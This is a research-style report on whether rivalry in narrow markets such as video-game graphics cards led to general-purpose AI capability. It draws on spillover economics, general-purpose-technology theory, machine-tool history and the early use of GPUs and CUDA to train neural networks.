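# Does competition in narrow product markets produce general-purpose AI capability?

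## What would count as a spillover from a narrow market

In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, on graphics cards that chipmakers had designed for video games. Gamers had paid for those cards, and the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes a "huge and competitive market" that drove down the cards' prices. Descendants of the same chips now train models that write software, translate and summarise.

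Companies also compete to sell voice search, video feeds and driverless rides, and some of what they paid for in doing so has contributed to general-purpose AI. How often does this happen, by what routes, and how much sooner did general capability arrive as a result? The answer matters for policy because rules written for the developers of the most capable general models may not cover a games company or a taxi service.

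### Markets, models and spillovers

Narrow commercial competition is rivalry between firms to sell a product that does one kind of job, such as rendering games or ranking videos. The market is narrow because of the product on sale, but the assets behind that product can be far more general. A graphics card that can multiply any two grids of numbers, for example, has many uses besides drawing games.

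General-purpose AI means a model that can do a wide range of tasks it was not separately built for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, by contrast with systems specialised for one function or domain. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how developers build the two. For a task-specific system, developers start from a task and express it as example inputs with the right answers attached, such as loan applications marked repaid or defaulted. For a general-purpose model, they hide parts of a large body of raw text or images and train the model to fill them in. The resulting internal representation is also useful for tasks the model was not trained on.

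The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several problems in biology. Such borderline cases matter little here, since a game, a voice-search box and a video feed are all clearly narrow.

Economists use "spillover" for a benefit that reaches someone other than the firm that paid for it. In *The Importance of "Spillovers" in the Policy Mission*, Jaffe distinguishes knowledge spillovers, where outsiders learn from a firm's papers, patents, products or departing staff, from market spillovers, where buyers get something worth more to them than its price. Jaffe singles out instruments and materials that other researchers buy, because those researchers use them to make their own discoveries. A gaming card bought for a university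 laboratory is an example of such an instrument.

This report uses "spillover" more broadly than Jaffe, whose definition excludes benefits that stay inside the firm. When a company reuses software from its speech product in its general model, AI advances just as much as if a rival had picked the software up. Henderson and Cockburn's *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, a study of drug companies, found gains both from knowledge that crossed between programmes inside one firm and from other firms' research. Spillovers that stay inside a firm are called "internal reuse" here. Internal reuse needs extra scrutiny because a firm that expected to use an asset twice may have bought it partly for the second use, and the narrow product would then get credit for spending it only partly motivated. Benefits in the opposite direction, as when a general language model improves a voice assistant, are called "reverse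 flow" and do not count as spillovers.

Contests differ from markets, though accounts of AI history often conflate them. ImageNet, an annual competition at Stanford University, gave entrants a million colour images in 1,000 categories and scored their programs on new ones. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) recounts that the only team with a neural network won in 2012 with an error rate of 16%, while earlier winners had been above 25%. Nobody was selling anything in the contest, but the winning network ran on two gaming cards, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). An account that credits only the market or only the contest is therefore wrong, because customers had paid for the chips and academics had set up the contest.

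Publicly funded challenges, such as the desert races for driverless vehicles that the US defence research agency DARPA held in the 2000s, belong with the contests. Chess falls somewhere between contests and product markets, because companies funded it without a product market to compete in. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how the available computers steer research, notes that companies sponsored special chess hardware for the prestige of beating a human opponent.

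### Five channels

An asset can pass from a narrow product to general-purpose AI through any of five channels:

- Hardware, meaning chips and the machines around them. Gaming cards are the standard example.
- Methods, meaning ways to design or train a model. Researchers at Google first tested the transformer, the network design behind most current general-purpose models, on machine translation.
- Software and data. Google's DistBelief program, which spread the training of one network over many computers, was improving speech recognition by mid-2012, and its engineers devised a compact number format for it, bfloat16, that later AI chips adopted.
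- Money and computing capacity. Meta had processors on hand, when it turned to large language models, that it had ordered with short-video recommendations in mind.
- People and firms. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek grew out of a trading fund, High-Flyer.

Whether any of these sped up general-purpose AI is a separate matter, and to judge it one needs some idea of what training involves.

### What training a network takes

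A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on after a small adjustment. To train the network, developers repeatedly show it examples, measure how wrong its output is, and nudge every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. General-purpose models are trained in two stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples gives the model its breadth. Post-training then refines it, partly by rewarding good outputs.

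The weights of one layer form a grid, or matrix. If D numbers come in and F go out, the matrix holds D × F weights, and processing one example takes D × F multiplications and about as many additions. Programmers feed in a batch of B examples together, so the layer multiplies a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix, which takes 2 × B × D × F operations. A small layer with 1,000 numbers in and 1,000 out needs two million operations per example. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, call a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) reports that matrix-type operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic in training one layer of BERT, an early language model, but only 61% of the running time. Much of the remaining time was spent moving numbers in and out of memory.

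Each number in the resulting grid is an independent sum, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units can work on thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few complicated cores (4 to 8 in a laptop and rarely more than 64 in a server, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*) that excel at programs with many branching decisions. Graphics processors, or GPUs, have many simpler cores and much wider connections to memory, because drawing a game scene also requires multiplying many small matrices.

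Larger matrices also make more efficient use of a chip. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations on 2N² numbers, so doubling N doubles the operations per number fetched, and the chip spends less of its time waiting for memory. *How To Scale Your Model* gives this as a large part of why developers favour designs built from matrix multiplication.

Running a trained model, called inference, uses the same kind of multiplications as training but fewer of them. For each token (a word or piece of a word), inference takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six because it adds a backward pass, which uses two more operations per weight to calculate how each weight affected the error and another two to carry the correction back to earlier layers.

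Training and text generation also have different bottlenecks. According to *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024), arithmetic generally limits the core multiplications in training, while memory mostly limits them in text generation, because the model produces its tokens one after another. So a chip that a company buys or designs to serve a product is not necessarily suited to training new models. Google designed its first AI processor to run trained models. The second and third generations could also train them, which Dean explains meant designing a whole system of linked chips, because no single chip could finish a large training job in a reasonable time.

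Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A quick estimate is 6 × weights × tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. (*Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, puts the true factor typically between 5 and 8.) Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed. An NVIDIA A100, a GPU for data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. Training the example model in a week would therefore take about 32,000 A100s running at full speed.

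A large amount of training compute does not guarantee a capable model, because capability also depends on the quality of the methods and data. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and note that there is no standard way to measure it. They cite estimates that post-training techniques can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that recent progress has come mainly from better algorithms. If that holds generally, a spillover of methods could matter more than a large supply of chips, and it would be much harder to see.

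### What would have happened anyway

A gaming card in a research laboratory is proof that technology from a narrow market reached research. Whether it made a difference is harder to establish and requires a counterfactual test of whether general capability would have come without the narrow market and, if so, how much later. The answer is a delay in months or years, which can usually be estimated only roughly. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

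Many plausible accounts of spillovers fail this test because the asset would have been developed anyway. Jaffe, writing about government research grants, calls this problem displacement and gives an example. A company would have spent $500,000 a year on a project. With a grant that covers half the cost, it raises the budget to $600,000. The government has then paid $300,000 for $100,000 of extra research, or 33 cents of research per dollar granted, even though everyone involved can truthfully report that the grant sped the project up. The same problem arises in narrow markets. If film studios and laboratories would have bought parallel chips anyway, gamers can be credited only with making the chips cheaper and available sooner.

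Other claims of spillover fail because the asset came from universities or public funders. Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure for tracing an error back to each weight, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and says researchers had paired it with image-recognition networks by 1989. A company that got neural networks to work in a product twenty years later added something, perhaps a lot, but only that addition can count as a spillover from its market.

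An asset can be new and paid for by customers and still make little difference because something else is holding progress back. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Dean writes, computers could not take neural networks beyond "small, almost toy-sized problems". A better training method in 1992 would mostly have gone unused until computers got faster. Hooker compares breakthroughs to Tolstoy's happy families, because many conditions have to hold at once and the lack of any one is enough for failure. Crediting one necessary ingredient with the whole result overstates its contribution. If chips, data and methods each got full credit, the total would be far more than the progress there was.

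Hardware can also change which kind of AI gets built. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the transformer is dominant partly because it suits GPUs so well. A design that costs less to train attracts more experiments, better tools and more money, until it looks inevitable. Without gaming cards, general-purpose AI might have come later, or it might have used a different design that hardly anyone now tries. Estimating the delay in years would not account for the second possibility.

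### The markets nobody remembers

People remember the narrow markets that mattered to AI and forget the rest. From the 1980s, telecoms applications led to digital signal processors, another family of chips specialised for repetitive arithmetic. Dean likens the reasoning behind them to that behind AI chips, but they stayed in much narrower uses and seldom feature in explanations of why general-purpose AI arrived when it did. Product races in cameras or satellite navigation also funded clever engineering, which may have contributed nothing to AI or may have contributed in ways that nobody recorded.

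A list of famous spillovers therefore cannot yield a rate. If five narrow markets had contributed to general-purpose AI in some important way, that would be a strong regularity out of ten markets but would look more like luck out of five hundred, and nobody has counted the markets. Economists have similar trouble measuring spillovers in general. The evidence on the existence and size of knowledge spillovers is "quite thin", according to lecture slides from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, which also quote Paul Krugman's remark that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail". It helps to include a market with heavy spending, such as driverless cars, whether or not it produced spillovers, and to look at statistics on firms that researchers picked without regard to the outcome, but neither step removes the problem.

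The same four questions apply to every case, including the famous ones. What moved from the narrow market to general-purpose AI, and through which channel? Did sellers fund it because they were competing, or did a university or a government fund it? How much sooner did general capability arrive as a result? Did anyone foresee it?

A spillover counts as one whether or not anyone foresaw it, but foresight matters a good deal for whether anyone could have acted on it. Hooker calls the training of neural networks an "entirely unimagined use case" for graphics chips, so an official looking for AI risks in the games industry of the 1990s would have found little. But if a firm buys processors for a video feed while already planning to train language models on the spare ones, an official could find that plan in its budget papers.

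## Economic theory: why firms pay for inventions that others later reuse

A firm pays for research only if it expects to earn the money back. If an invention will be most valuable to an industry that does not exist yet, nobody in that industry can promise to pay for it. Economists have studied this problem mainly through the idea of a general-purpose technology, which is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further invention in the sectors that use it.

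### Too little, too late

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) give the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. Each performs one generic function that many industries need. The engine and the motor provide continuous rotary motion, and the semiconductor provides binary logic. The range of uses was rarely obvious at the start. Transistors went into hearing aids first, then radios, and only later into televisions and computers.

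The theory depends mainly on the link between invention in the technology and invention by its users. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing around 1900 and over 80% by 1930. Cheaper power explains only part of the resulting gain. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so managers had to group the machines around it. Small electric motors let them put each machine wherever the work flowed best, and they redesigned whole factories. Better motors made redesigning a factory more worthwhile, and the redesigned factories gave motor makers a bigger market and so more reason to improve their motors.

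On this scheme a graphics processor belongs to a general-purpose technology, semiconductors, while games and AI are two of the sectors that use it. (General-purpose AI may be a general-purpose technology as well, but the first term describes what a model can do and the second describes a role in the economy.)

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg find two externalities, meaning effects on people who had no part in a decision. One is between the seller of the technology and its users, because no single price gives both sides the full return on what they invent. When a chipmaker doubles the speed of a chip, its customers can build better products, and the chipmaker recovers some of their gain through the price. But any price above the cost of production reduces the customers' return on their own research, and a price equal to that cost leaves the chipmaker with nothing to pay for its research.

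The other externality is among the users. When a sector starts buying chips, it enlarges the market and gives the chipmaker more reason to improve them, which helps every other sector. A maker of medical scanners benefits when video games sell well, but it pays the games industry nothing for that benefit. Each sector would prefer the others to pay the fixed cost of better chips.

If all these firms deal with one another only through ordinary buying and selling, both sides innovate "too little, too late". To prove this, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that the seller gains less from a small improvement than its users gain together, which they think is more plausible than the reverse. Binding agreements to develop technology jointly would help, but they also benefit outsiders, so firms sign too few.

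One large and demanding customer can partly make up for this. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Defense Department was willing to pay for electronic components far more advanced than anyone could then make, and it guaranteed purchases. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider it a coincidence that this customer was a government, since the Bell telephone system and IBM also drove fundamental advances in microelectronics, and nineteenth-century railways drove similar advances in steel. Millions of gamers who want faster graphics every year could presumably have the same effect.

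Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey review objections to the concept of a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They conclude that the concept remains useful, partly because newer versions of the theory do not require such a technology to cause surges or slowdowns in the whole economy. The argument here depends only on the links between sellers and users.

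### Who pays for the first version

Two decades later, Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, asked where such technologies come from. An inventor may know exactly how to build something and what its first customers will pay, but not know what firms in other industries could do with it. Bresnahan calls knowledge of these other uses entrepreneurial knowledge, and it is especially scarce when the other firms have not yet made the inventions that would complement the original one.

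The model is short. Inventing A costs r in research and earns its inventor V(A) by itself. Another invention, B, could be combined with A to create extra value, V(A,B), of which A's inventor would receive a share, written here as λ. The chance that A's inventor foresees the combination and can count on it is k. Then:

incentive to invent A = V(A) − r + λ × k × V(A,B)

Somebody invents A if the total is positive. Suppose the research costs 120, the combination is worth 200, and A's inventor gets half of that. The table shows the incentive to invent A for two sizes of narrow market.

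| Chance of foreseeing the combination (k) | Narrow market worth 100 | Narrow market worth 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | +10 |
| 0.1 | −10 | +20 |
| 0.3 | +10 | +40 |

If the market for A is worth 100, the inventor needs a better than one-in-five chance of foreseeing B to go ahead, but if it is worth 130, the inventor will go ahead with no chance of foreseeing B. Narrow demand can therefore replace foresight. If customers who want A for its own sake will pay 30 more for it, that is worth as much to the inventor as a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of foreseeing B.

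Once A is on sale, another inventor may have a reason to develop B. Suppose B also costs 120 and earns only 100 alone. Before A exists, nobody has reason to develop B either, although the pair would return 160 more than they cost. Once A is on sale, B's inventor can buy one, take it apart and see that the two fit together. If that inventor is then certain that the combination will work and receives the other half of its value, the incentive to invent B rises from −20 to +80.

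Stronger patents for the first inventor do not solve the problem. If A's share rises from 50% to 90%, an inventor with no foresight still faces a payoff of −20, because the larger share is multiplied by zero. Bresnahan calls this "pushing on a rope". B's share also falls to at most 10%, worth 20, which eliminates B's incentive.

The counterfactual test can also be expressed as a delay, using the same numbers. Bresnahan notes that an invention without enough early demand may arrive late rather than never, for instance because progress elsewhere makes research cheaper. If the cost of inventing A falls by 5% a year, it drops from 120 to below 100 in the fourth year, and even the smaller market will then pay for it. The larger market has brought A forward by about four years. If costs fall by 20% a year, it has brought A forward by only one year, so a narrow market deserves credit for fewer years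 when progress elsewhere is cutting research costs quickly.

In this model, a firm that would make both inventions itself keeps the whole 200, so on the figures above it needs only a one-in-nine chance of success to break even. It also probably knows its own plans better than a stranger would. It may therefore go ahead with research for a narrow market worth only 100, even though sales in that market alone would never cover the cost.

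Separate firms cannot always get the same advantage by merging. Jones (2012), in *Comment on "Generality, Recombination, and Reuse"*, points out that firms that cannot foresee the combination do not know whom to merge with. Jones doubts that a government would know better, and so favours broad support for research, including tax credits for commercial work, over picking winners. Jones also applies the model to university science, where researchers publish freely and receive no share of later profits. This leaves ample profit for whoever builds on the work, but gives professors little reason to spend hours explaining it to companies. A firm selling a product has more reason to explain it to potential buyers.

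### Three detours in computing

Bresnahan tests the idea on the history of computing and finds a pattern he calls an inversion. Firms pay to develop the first version of a technology for a moderately valuable use, and other inventors then discover the uses that matter most. The alternative is a planned initiative, in which one firm foresees the applications and builds the technology for them.

Scientists and engineers, often with military money, developed the electronic computer for calculations such as artillery tables. IBM was already selling machines for business records in the 1930s, but it put nearly all its research into mechanical and electromechanical equipment. Howard Aiken, one of the computer's developers, expected the whole US market to come to four or five machines, according to a volume from the National Academies, and IBM's studies estimated demand for one early model at about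 25. Once scientific computers existed, IBM and its rivals could see how to adapt them to accounting and stock control, and businesses would pay far more for those uses than science could.

Personal computers also spread beyond the market they were built for. Their makers in the late 1970s designed them for hobbyists, homes and schools. The Apple II had colour, which appealed to games developers, but its screen was only 40 characters wide, too narrow to work well for spreadsheets and word processing. Outside developers then wrote a spreadsheet, VisiCalc, and a successful word processor, WordStar, which turned personal computers into office equipment.

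The internet is the case hardest to reconcile with the idea that foresight is enough. For a dozen years before it took off, banks, publishers and technology companies had spent heavily on online services for the public. They knew that people would want to shop, read and send messages online, but not which mix of services would attract enough of them. A government-sponsored research network overtook all of these services, helped by the web, which was originally built to let physicists share data.

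These histories support the claim that a narrow use can pay for a general technology, but they give much less support to the claim that narrow commercial competition does so. Military and scientific budgets paid for the early computer and the early internet, and only the personal computer grew out of firms competing for ordinary customers. Bresnahan also admits that he looked for cases of scarce foresight where he expected to find them, in the automation of office work. The chapter does include contrasting cases, such as the minicomputer, which engineers designed for other engineers and whose uses they understood from the start.

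Bresnahan also warns against treating any one detour as essential. Many routes can lead to the same technology, and a varied economy will probably find one of them.

### Moving an invention to a new job

Some reuse requires very little new invention. In *The Economic Implications of Exaptation*, Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman (2002) borrow the term "exaptation" from evolutionary biology to describe using a technology for a function it was not developed for. Exaptation moves one technology into a new setting, unlike recombination, which joins two. The feature that proves useful may have contributed nothing to the original product. For example, plastics makers after the Second World War built much of their business on unwanted by-products of oil refining.

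Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 and sold it to offices as a dictating machine. The next year he published a list of ten possible uses, including reproducing music. Other people put the machine into coin-operated jukeboxes, its first big success, but Edison resisted this use until the mid-1890s. He had, in a sense, foreseen recorded music, but he did not invest in it. Bresnahan makes a similar point about the many early forecasts that computers would be useful for everything. In the model, k therefore has to mean knowledge specific enough to guide investment.

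Reusing a finished technology can be cheap. Dew and colleagues report that Westinghouse needed only a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to turn existing wireless equipment into a home radio set. Nobody would have funded decades of wireless research for a broadcasting audience that did not exist.

Engineers usually then develop the borrowed technology further to suit its new use, and the new customers pay for that work. The original narrow market therefore deserves credit only for the technology as it was when first borrowed, plus any later improvements its own customers funded. Dew and colleagues call exaptation pervasive, but they give selected successes as examples and do not measure how often it happens. Patent statistics provide slightly better evidence of its frequency.

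### Guns, sewing machines and bicycles

The best-known history of skills moving between product markets is Rosenberg's (1963) *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, a study of the American firms that made machines for cutting and shaping metal. Their customers sold quite different products but had the same mechanical problems, which Rosenberg called technological convergence. For example, Hintz explains on the blog of the National Museum of American History that forging and milling a revolver's trigger is similar to forging and milling part of a sewing machine.

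These industries often shared factories and machines. Albert Pope had the first Columbia bicycles built in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine plant in Hartford, Connecticut, and the earliest English bicycles also came out of a sewing-machine factory. Lathes developed to form bicycle wheel hubs were later used to shape crankpins for locomotives. When demand for bicycles fell after 1900, several bicycle makers switched to cars.

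Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, traces the process at Brown and Sharpe of Rhode Island. The company won a contract to mass-produce sewing machines in the late 1850s, and most of its important machine tools came out of that work. During the Civil War, the head of a nearby rifle works asked for machines, which led Brown and Sharpe to develop a lathe with a self-turning tool holder. The company then used the design to make sewing machines and also sold it. In the 1870s, the head of its sewing-machine department proposed a precision grinder, correctly expecting that other manufacturers would want one.

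Workers also spread the knowledge when they changed jobs, which shows how hard it can be for a firm to keep reusable skills to itself. Thomson identifies 106 prominent workers at Brown and Sharpe, of whom almost 70% left for other firms. Eleven of the firms they joined or founded made cars, car parts or tractors. Brown and Sharpe used only about 10% of the patents that these leavers obtained during and after their time there, and its managers often complained about rivals poaching staff. Most of the names come from a list the company drew up for a planned company history, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about ordinary machinists.

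Rosenberg notes that the US government was a major producer and buyer of firearms, the industry where many of the methods began. Competition for sewing-machine and bicycle customers deserves credit for spreading and refining those methods. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's account to computing and stresses one part of it, the shared knowledge that builds up in a competitive industry of suppliers. By that reasoning, spillovers come more often from the toolmaker behind a product, such as a chip company, than from the brand that consumers know.

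### What rivalry adds

The worked example doesn't require rivalry, since a monopolist with a narrow market worth 130 would also invent A. But rivals do make waiting less valuable. A lone inventor of A might wait until B appeared and the gains were clearer, but with many potential inventors, as Bresnahan's model assumes, someone else would invent A first.

Rivals also try different things at once. Nobody knew what a business computer should look like, even after seeing a scientific one, and several companies competed to find out before IBM won. Attempts at innovation normally fail, as Rosenberg emphasises in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, so a dozen attempts are much more likely to produce something than one, though they also duplicate a good deal of work.

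Economists have long disputed whether more competition leads to more research overall. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell, Griffith and Howitt, 2005) argued that the relationship is an upside-down U, in which research first rises with competition and then falls. A firm's incentive to do research is the difference between its profit with the innovation and its profit without it. If two evenly matched firms compete gently and earn 50 each, and an innovation would raise the winner's profit to 100, the gain is 50. If fierce competition cuts their profits to 10 each and the winner would earn 90, the gain is 80, so both have more reason to innovate to escape it. A firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing would gain 50 by catching up under gentle competition but only 10 under fierce competition, so when competition is fierce it may give up.

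When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and more competition speeds up research. When competition is already intense, leaders pull away quickly, so many industries consist of a leader and discouraged followers, and more competition slows research down. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted-U curve in data on British listed companies from 1973 to 1994, measuring innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Hashmi (2013) repeated the test for US manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. The curve is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about some industries, not a law. It also describes only the amount of innovation, and a race to add features to a product could produce many patents but nothing that another industry would want.

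A larger market spreads the fixed cost of a design over more buyers. If a chip costs $500 million to design and 50 million gamers buy it, each must contribute $10 to the design. If only 10,000 researchers bought it, each would have to contribute $50,000. Making chips in volume also teaches manufacturers to make them more cheaply, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg count among the reasons that standard electronic components displaced purpose-built mechanical ones. But competition can either increase or reduce scale. It attracts buyers by lowering prices, but it also splits them between rival designs, each with its own fixed cost.

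### When nothing carries over

The theory also implies that many narrow markets will produce nothing that others can reuse. The simplest reason is that a product may be designed for only one job. Bresnahan considers industries that can choose between a cheap technology tailored to their own needs and a general version that costs more to develop. A firm under pressure to ship will often choose the tailored one. If it fits nothing else, V(A,B) is zero, even if the product sells very well. Sometimes a supplier later notices what several tailored versions have in common and builds a general one, though strong patents on the tailored versions can prevent this.

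Secrecy affects B's inventor, who can benefit from A only by learning that it exists and how it behaves. Outsiders can learn a lot from a chip on open sale, and more if its maker publishes tools for programmers, as NVIDIA did with CUDA, its software for running general calculations on graphics cards. They learn much less about a method that a company uses only on its own servers. Staff may still take the method with them when they leave, as Brown and Sharpe's did, and the company can reuse it internally, so secrecy tends to change who benefits and how soon rather than whether anyone does.

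Competition can also destroy the profits that pay for research. In the worked example, if a price war cuts the value of the narrow market from 130 to 110, the incentive for an inventor without foresight falls from +10 to −10 and the project never starts. But if the asset already exists, the same price war makes it cheaper for a university laboratory to buy. Fierce competition between chipmakers could therefore spread this year's chips more widely while leaving less money to design the next ones.

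## Video games: graphics chips and game engines

Gaming graphics cards are the best-documented spillover from a narrow market into general-purpose AI. Researchers who used them recorded which card they used, how long training took and how much the card sped it up, so we can very roughly estimate how many years gamers' spending saved AI research.

### From fixed circuits to programmable ones

Arcade machines had special video circuits from the 1970s because memory was expensive, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), and Sony coined the term GPU for the graphics chip in its first PlayStation, released in 1994. Film animators and owners of expensive workstations also used graphics hardware, and demand from gamers increased the number of units sold.

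In the late 1990s, 3dfx, ATI and NVIDIA were among the companies competing to sell 3D graphics cards to PC gamers. 3dfx led at first with its Voodoo cards but fell behind, and in December 2000 NVIDIA agreed to buy its main assets. ATI and NVIDIA were the main rivals over the following years, when researchers began using the cards for their own work.

Early graphics cards could perform only the steps their designers had wired into them. *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (Peddie, 2025) describes a fixed sequence of circuits that positioned triangles, lit them, covered them with surface patterns called textures and coloured the pixels, all to produce as many frames per second as possible. A developer who wanted water to ripple in a new way could adjust the settings but couldn't change the calculation the circuits performed.

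Programmable cards, such as NVIDIA's GeForce 3 of 2001, let developers replace some of those steps with their own short programs, called shaders. A vertex shader moves the corners of triangles, and a pixel shader runs once for every pixel to work out its colour. No pixel's result depends on its neighbour's, so the chip can run the pixel programs in any order, and as many at once as it has circuits for. Developers wanted shaders to make games look better, but programmability also made the chips useful for other kinds of arithmetic.

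Research papers of the time reflect the rivalry. In *GPU implementation of neural networks* (2004), Oh and Jung called graphics hardware "increasingly competitive as regards speed, programmability, and price". A year later, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard priced a high-end card at $200 to $500 and reported that their program ran twice as fast on the latest generation of cards as on the previous one.

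### Calculations disguised as graphics

To multiply two matrices on a graphics card, programmers still had to make it draw a picture whose colour values were the answer.

Oh and Jung wanted to speed up a neural network that finds text in images. They stored the network's weights as one texture and a large batch of inputs as another, then had the graphics card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row 3 and column 7, the pixel shader fetched row 3 of the weights and column 7 of the inputs, multiplied them pair by pair, and wrote the sum as the pixel's colour. The finished picture was the product of the weight and input matrices. A second round of drawing added a constant to each number and applied the network's activation function. In a network with several layers, the resulting picture became the input texture for the next layer.

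Oh and Jung's network ran about 20 times as fast on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro as on an ordinary processor. Creating the textures, rather than doing arithmetic, took nearly nine-tenths of the card's time. But the speedup was only for running the network, which they had already trained.

Training was more complicated. Steinkraus and colleagues needed about twenty different shaders to pass examples forward through a small network, trace the errors back and update the weights. A pixel shader could not read the results being computed for neighbouring pixels, so even adding up a long row of numbers took several rounds of drawing. ATI's card also kept only 24 bits for each number, so rounding wiped out some of the many tiny corrections that training adds up. The resulting network made about twice as many errors as one trained on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA's GeForce 6800 Ultra kept 32 bits and did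 not have this problem. Neither company had published enough about its chips' memory for outsiders to tune their programs properly.

Graphics chips looked faster than they were because they were compared with unoptimised code on ordinary processors. On the largest network, the NVIDIA card trained 3.3 times as fast as a basic program on a Pentium 4. Intel's tuned mathematics library made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card's advantage over well-written code was only about 1.5-fold. Similarly, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006) reports a speed-up of 3.1 to 4.1 times on a graphics chip, against 2.4 to 3.0 times from reorganising the calculation on an ordinary processor. Abandoning graphics chips in 2006 would have set neural networks back by about a year of normal progress in processors.

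Many of these early users of graphics chips were working on narrow products themselves. Steinkraus and Simard worked at Microsoft, and their paper reports that training a handwriting recogniser took three weeks or more, depending on the language. Demand for narrow products therefore paid for the chips and gave some researchers a reason to try them.

### CUDA and who paid for it

NVIDIA introduced CUDA in 2006, and from 2007 programmers could write calculations for its cards in a language close to C, without having to express them in terms of triangles or textures. Also in 2006, NVIDIA replaced the separate vertex and pixel circuits in its chips with one pool of identical cores that could do a broader range of operations, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

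In a March 2026 speech to customers and developers, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had not been able to afford CUDA at the time, that it "consumed the vast majority of our company's profits" and that it spread "on the backs of GeForce", NVIDIA's gaming cards (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). People who never wrote a program bought chips that could run CUDA, and a student with a gaming PC already owned the hardware for an experiment.

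The claim about profits is unverified. Huang gave no figures and did not say whether the cost included the extra circuitry on every chip or only the work on software. NVIDIA's annual accounts report research and development spending as a single total, so they can't be used to check the claim. Huang also benefits from this story, since it makes the company's present position look like a reward for twenty years of patience. The claim about GeForce is easier to believe because the best-known early experiments with CUDA used consumer cards.

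The outcome may not have depended entirely on NVIDIA's decision. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that ATI was also adapting its chips for general calculations, and both companies marketed their chips for that purpose. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang recalled that there were perhaps 10 to 30 parallel-computing companies thirty years earlier and that only NVIDIA survived. He attributes its survival to speeding up applications alongside the ordinary processor instead of trying to replace it. Income from gamers must have helped too.

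Competition made graphics cards cheap and each generation faster, but it doesn't fully explain CUDA. NVIDIA needed profits to pay for this software, which few gamers would ever use.

NVIDIA deliberately spent gaming money on general computing, which complicates the idea that the spillover was an accident. The company had at least some of the foresight that k represents in Bresnahan's model, but it was betting on parallel calculation in general. Peddie lists climate models, fluid dynamics, cryptography and finance among the programs that scientists moved to GPUs once CUDA and a rival system, OpenCL, were available. If an official had asked NVIDIA in 2006 what CUDA was for, the company would probably have described simulations rather than AI that writes software.

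### Neural networks on gaming cards

The results improved quickly once researchers had CUDA and faster cards. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) trained image-recognition networks about 100 times as fast on an NVIDIA card as on an ordinary processor.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, made a more careful comparison, in which the ordinary processor ran a tuned mathematics library. They trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data. Recent networks of this kind had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, and the team wanted 100 million. For a network with 45 million weights, a GeForce GTX 280 graphics card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor took more than a day.

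The advantage ranged from 12-fold for small networks to 72-fold for large ones, because large matrices keep more of the card busy. A network of many small matrices gained only about tenfold. Moving data on and off the card was also slow. When the team multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, arithmetic took 0.5% of the time and copying took the rest, so they kept the weights on the card throughout training.

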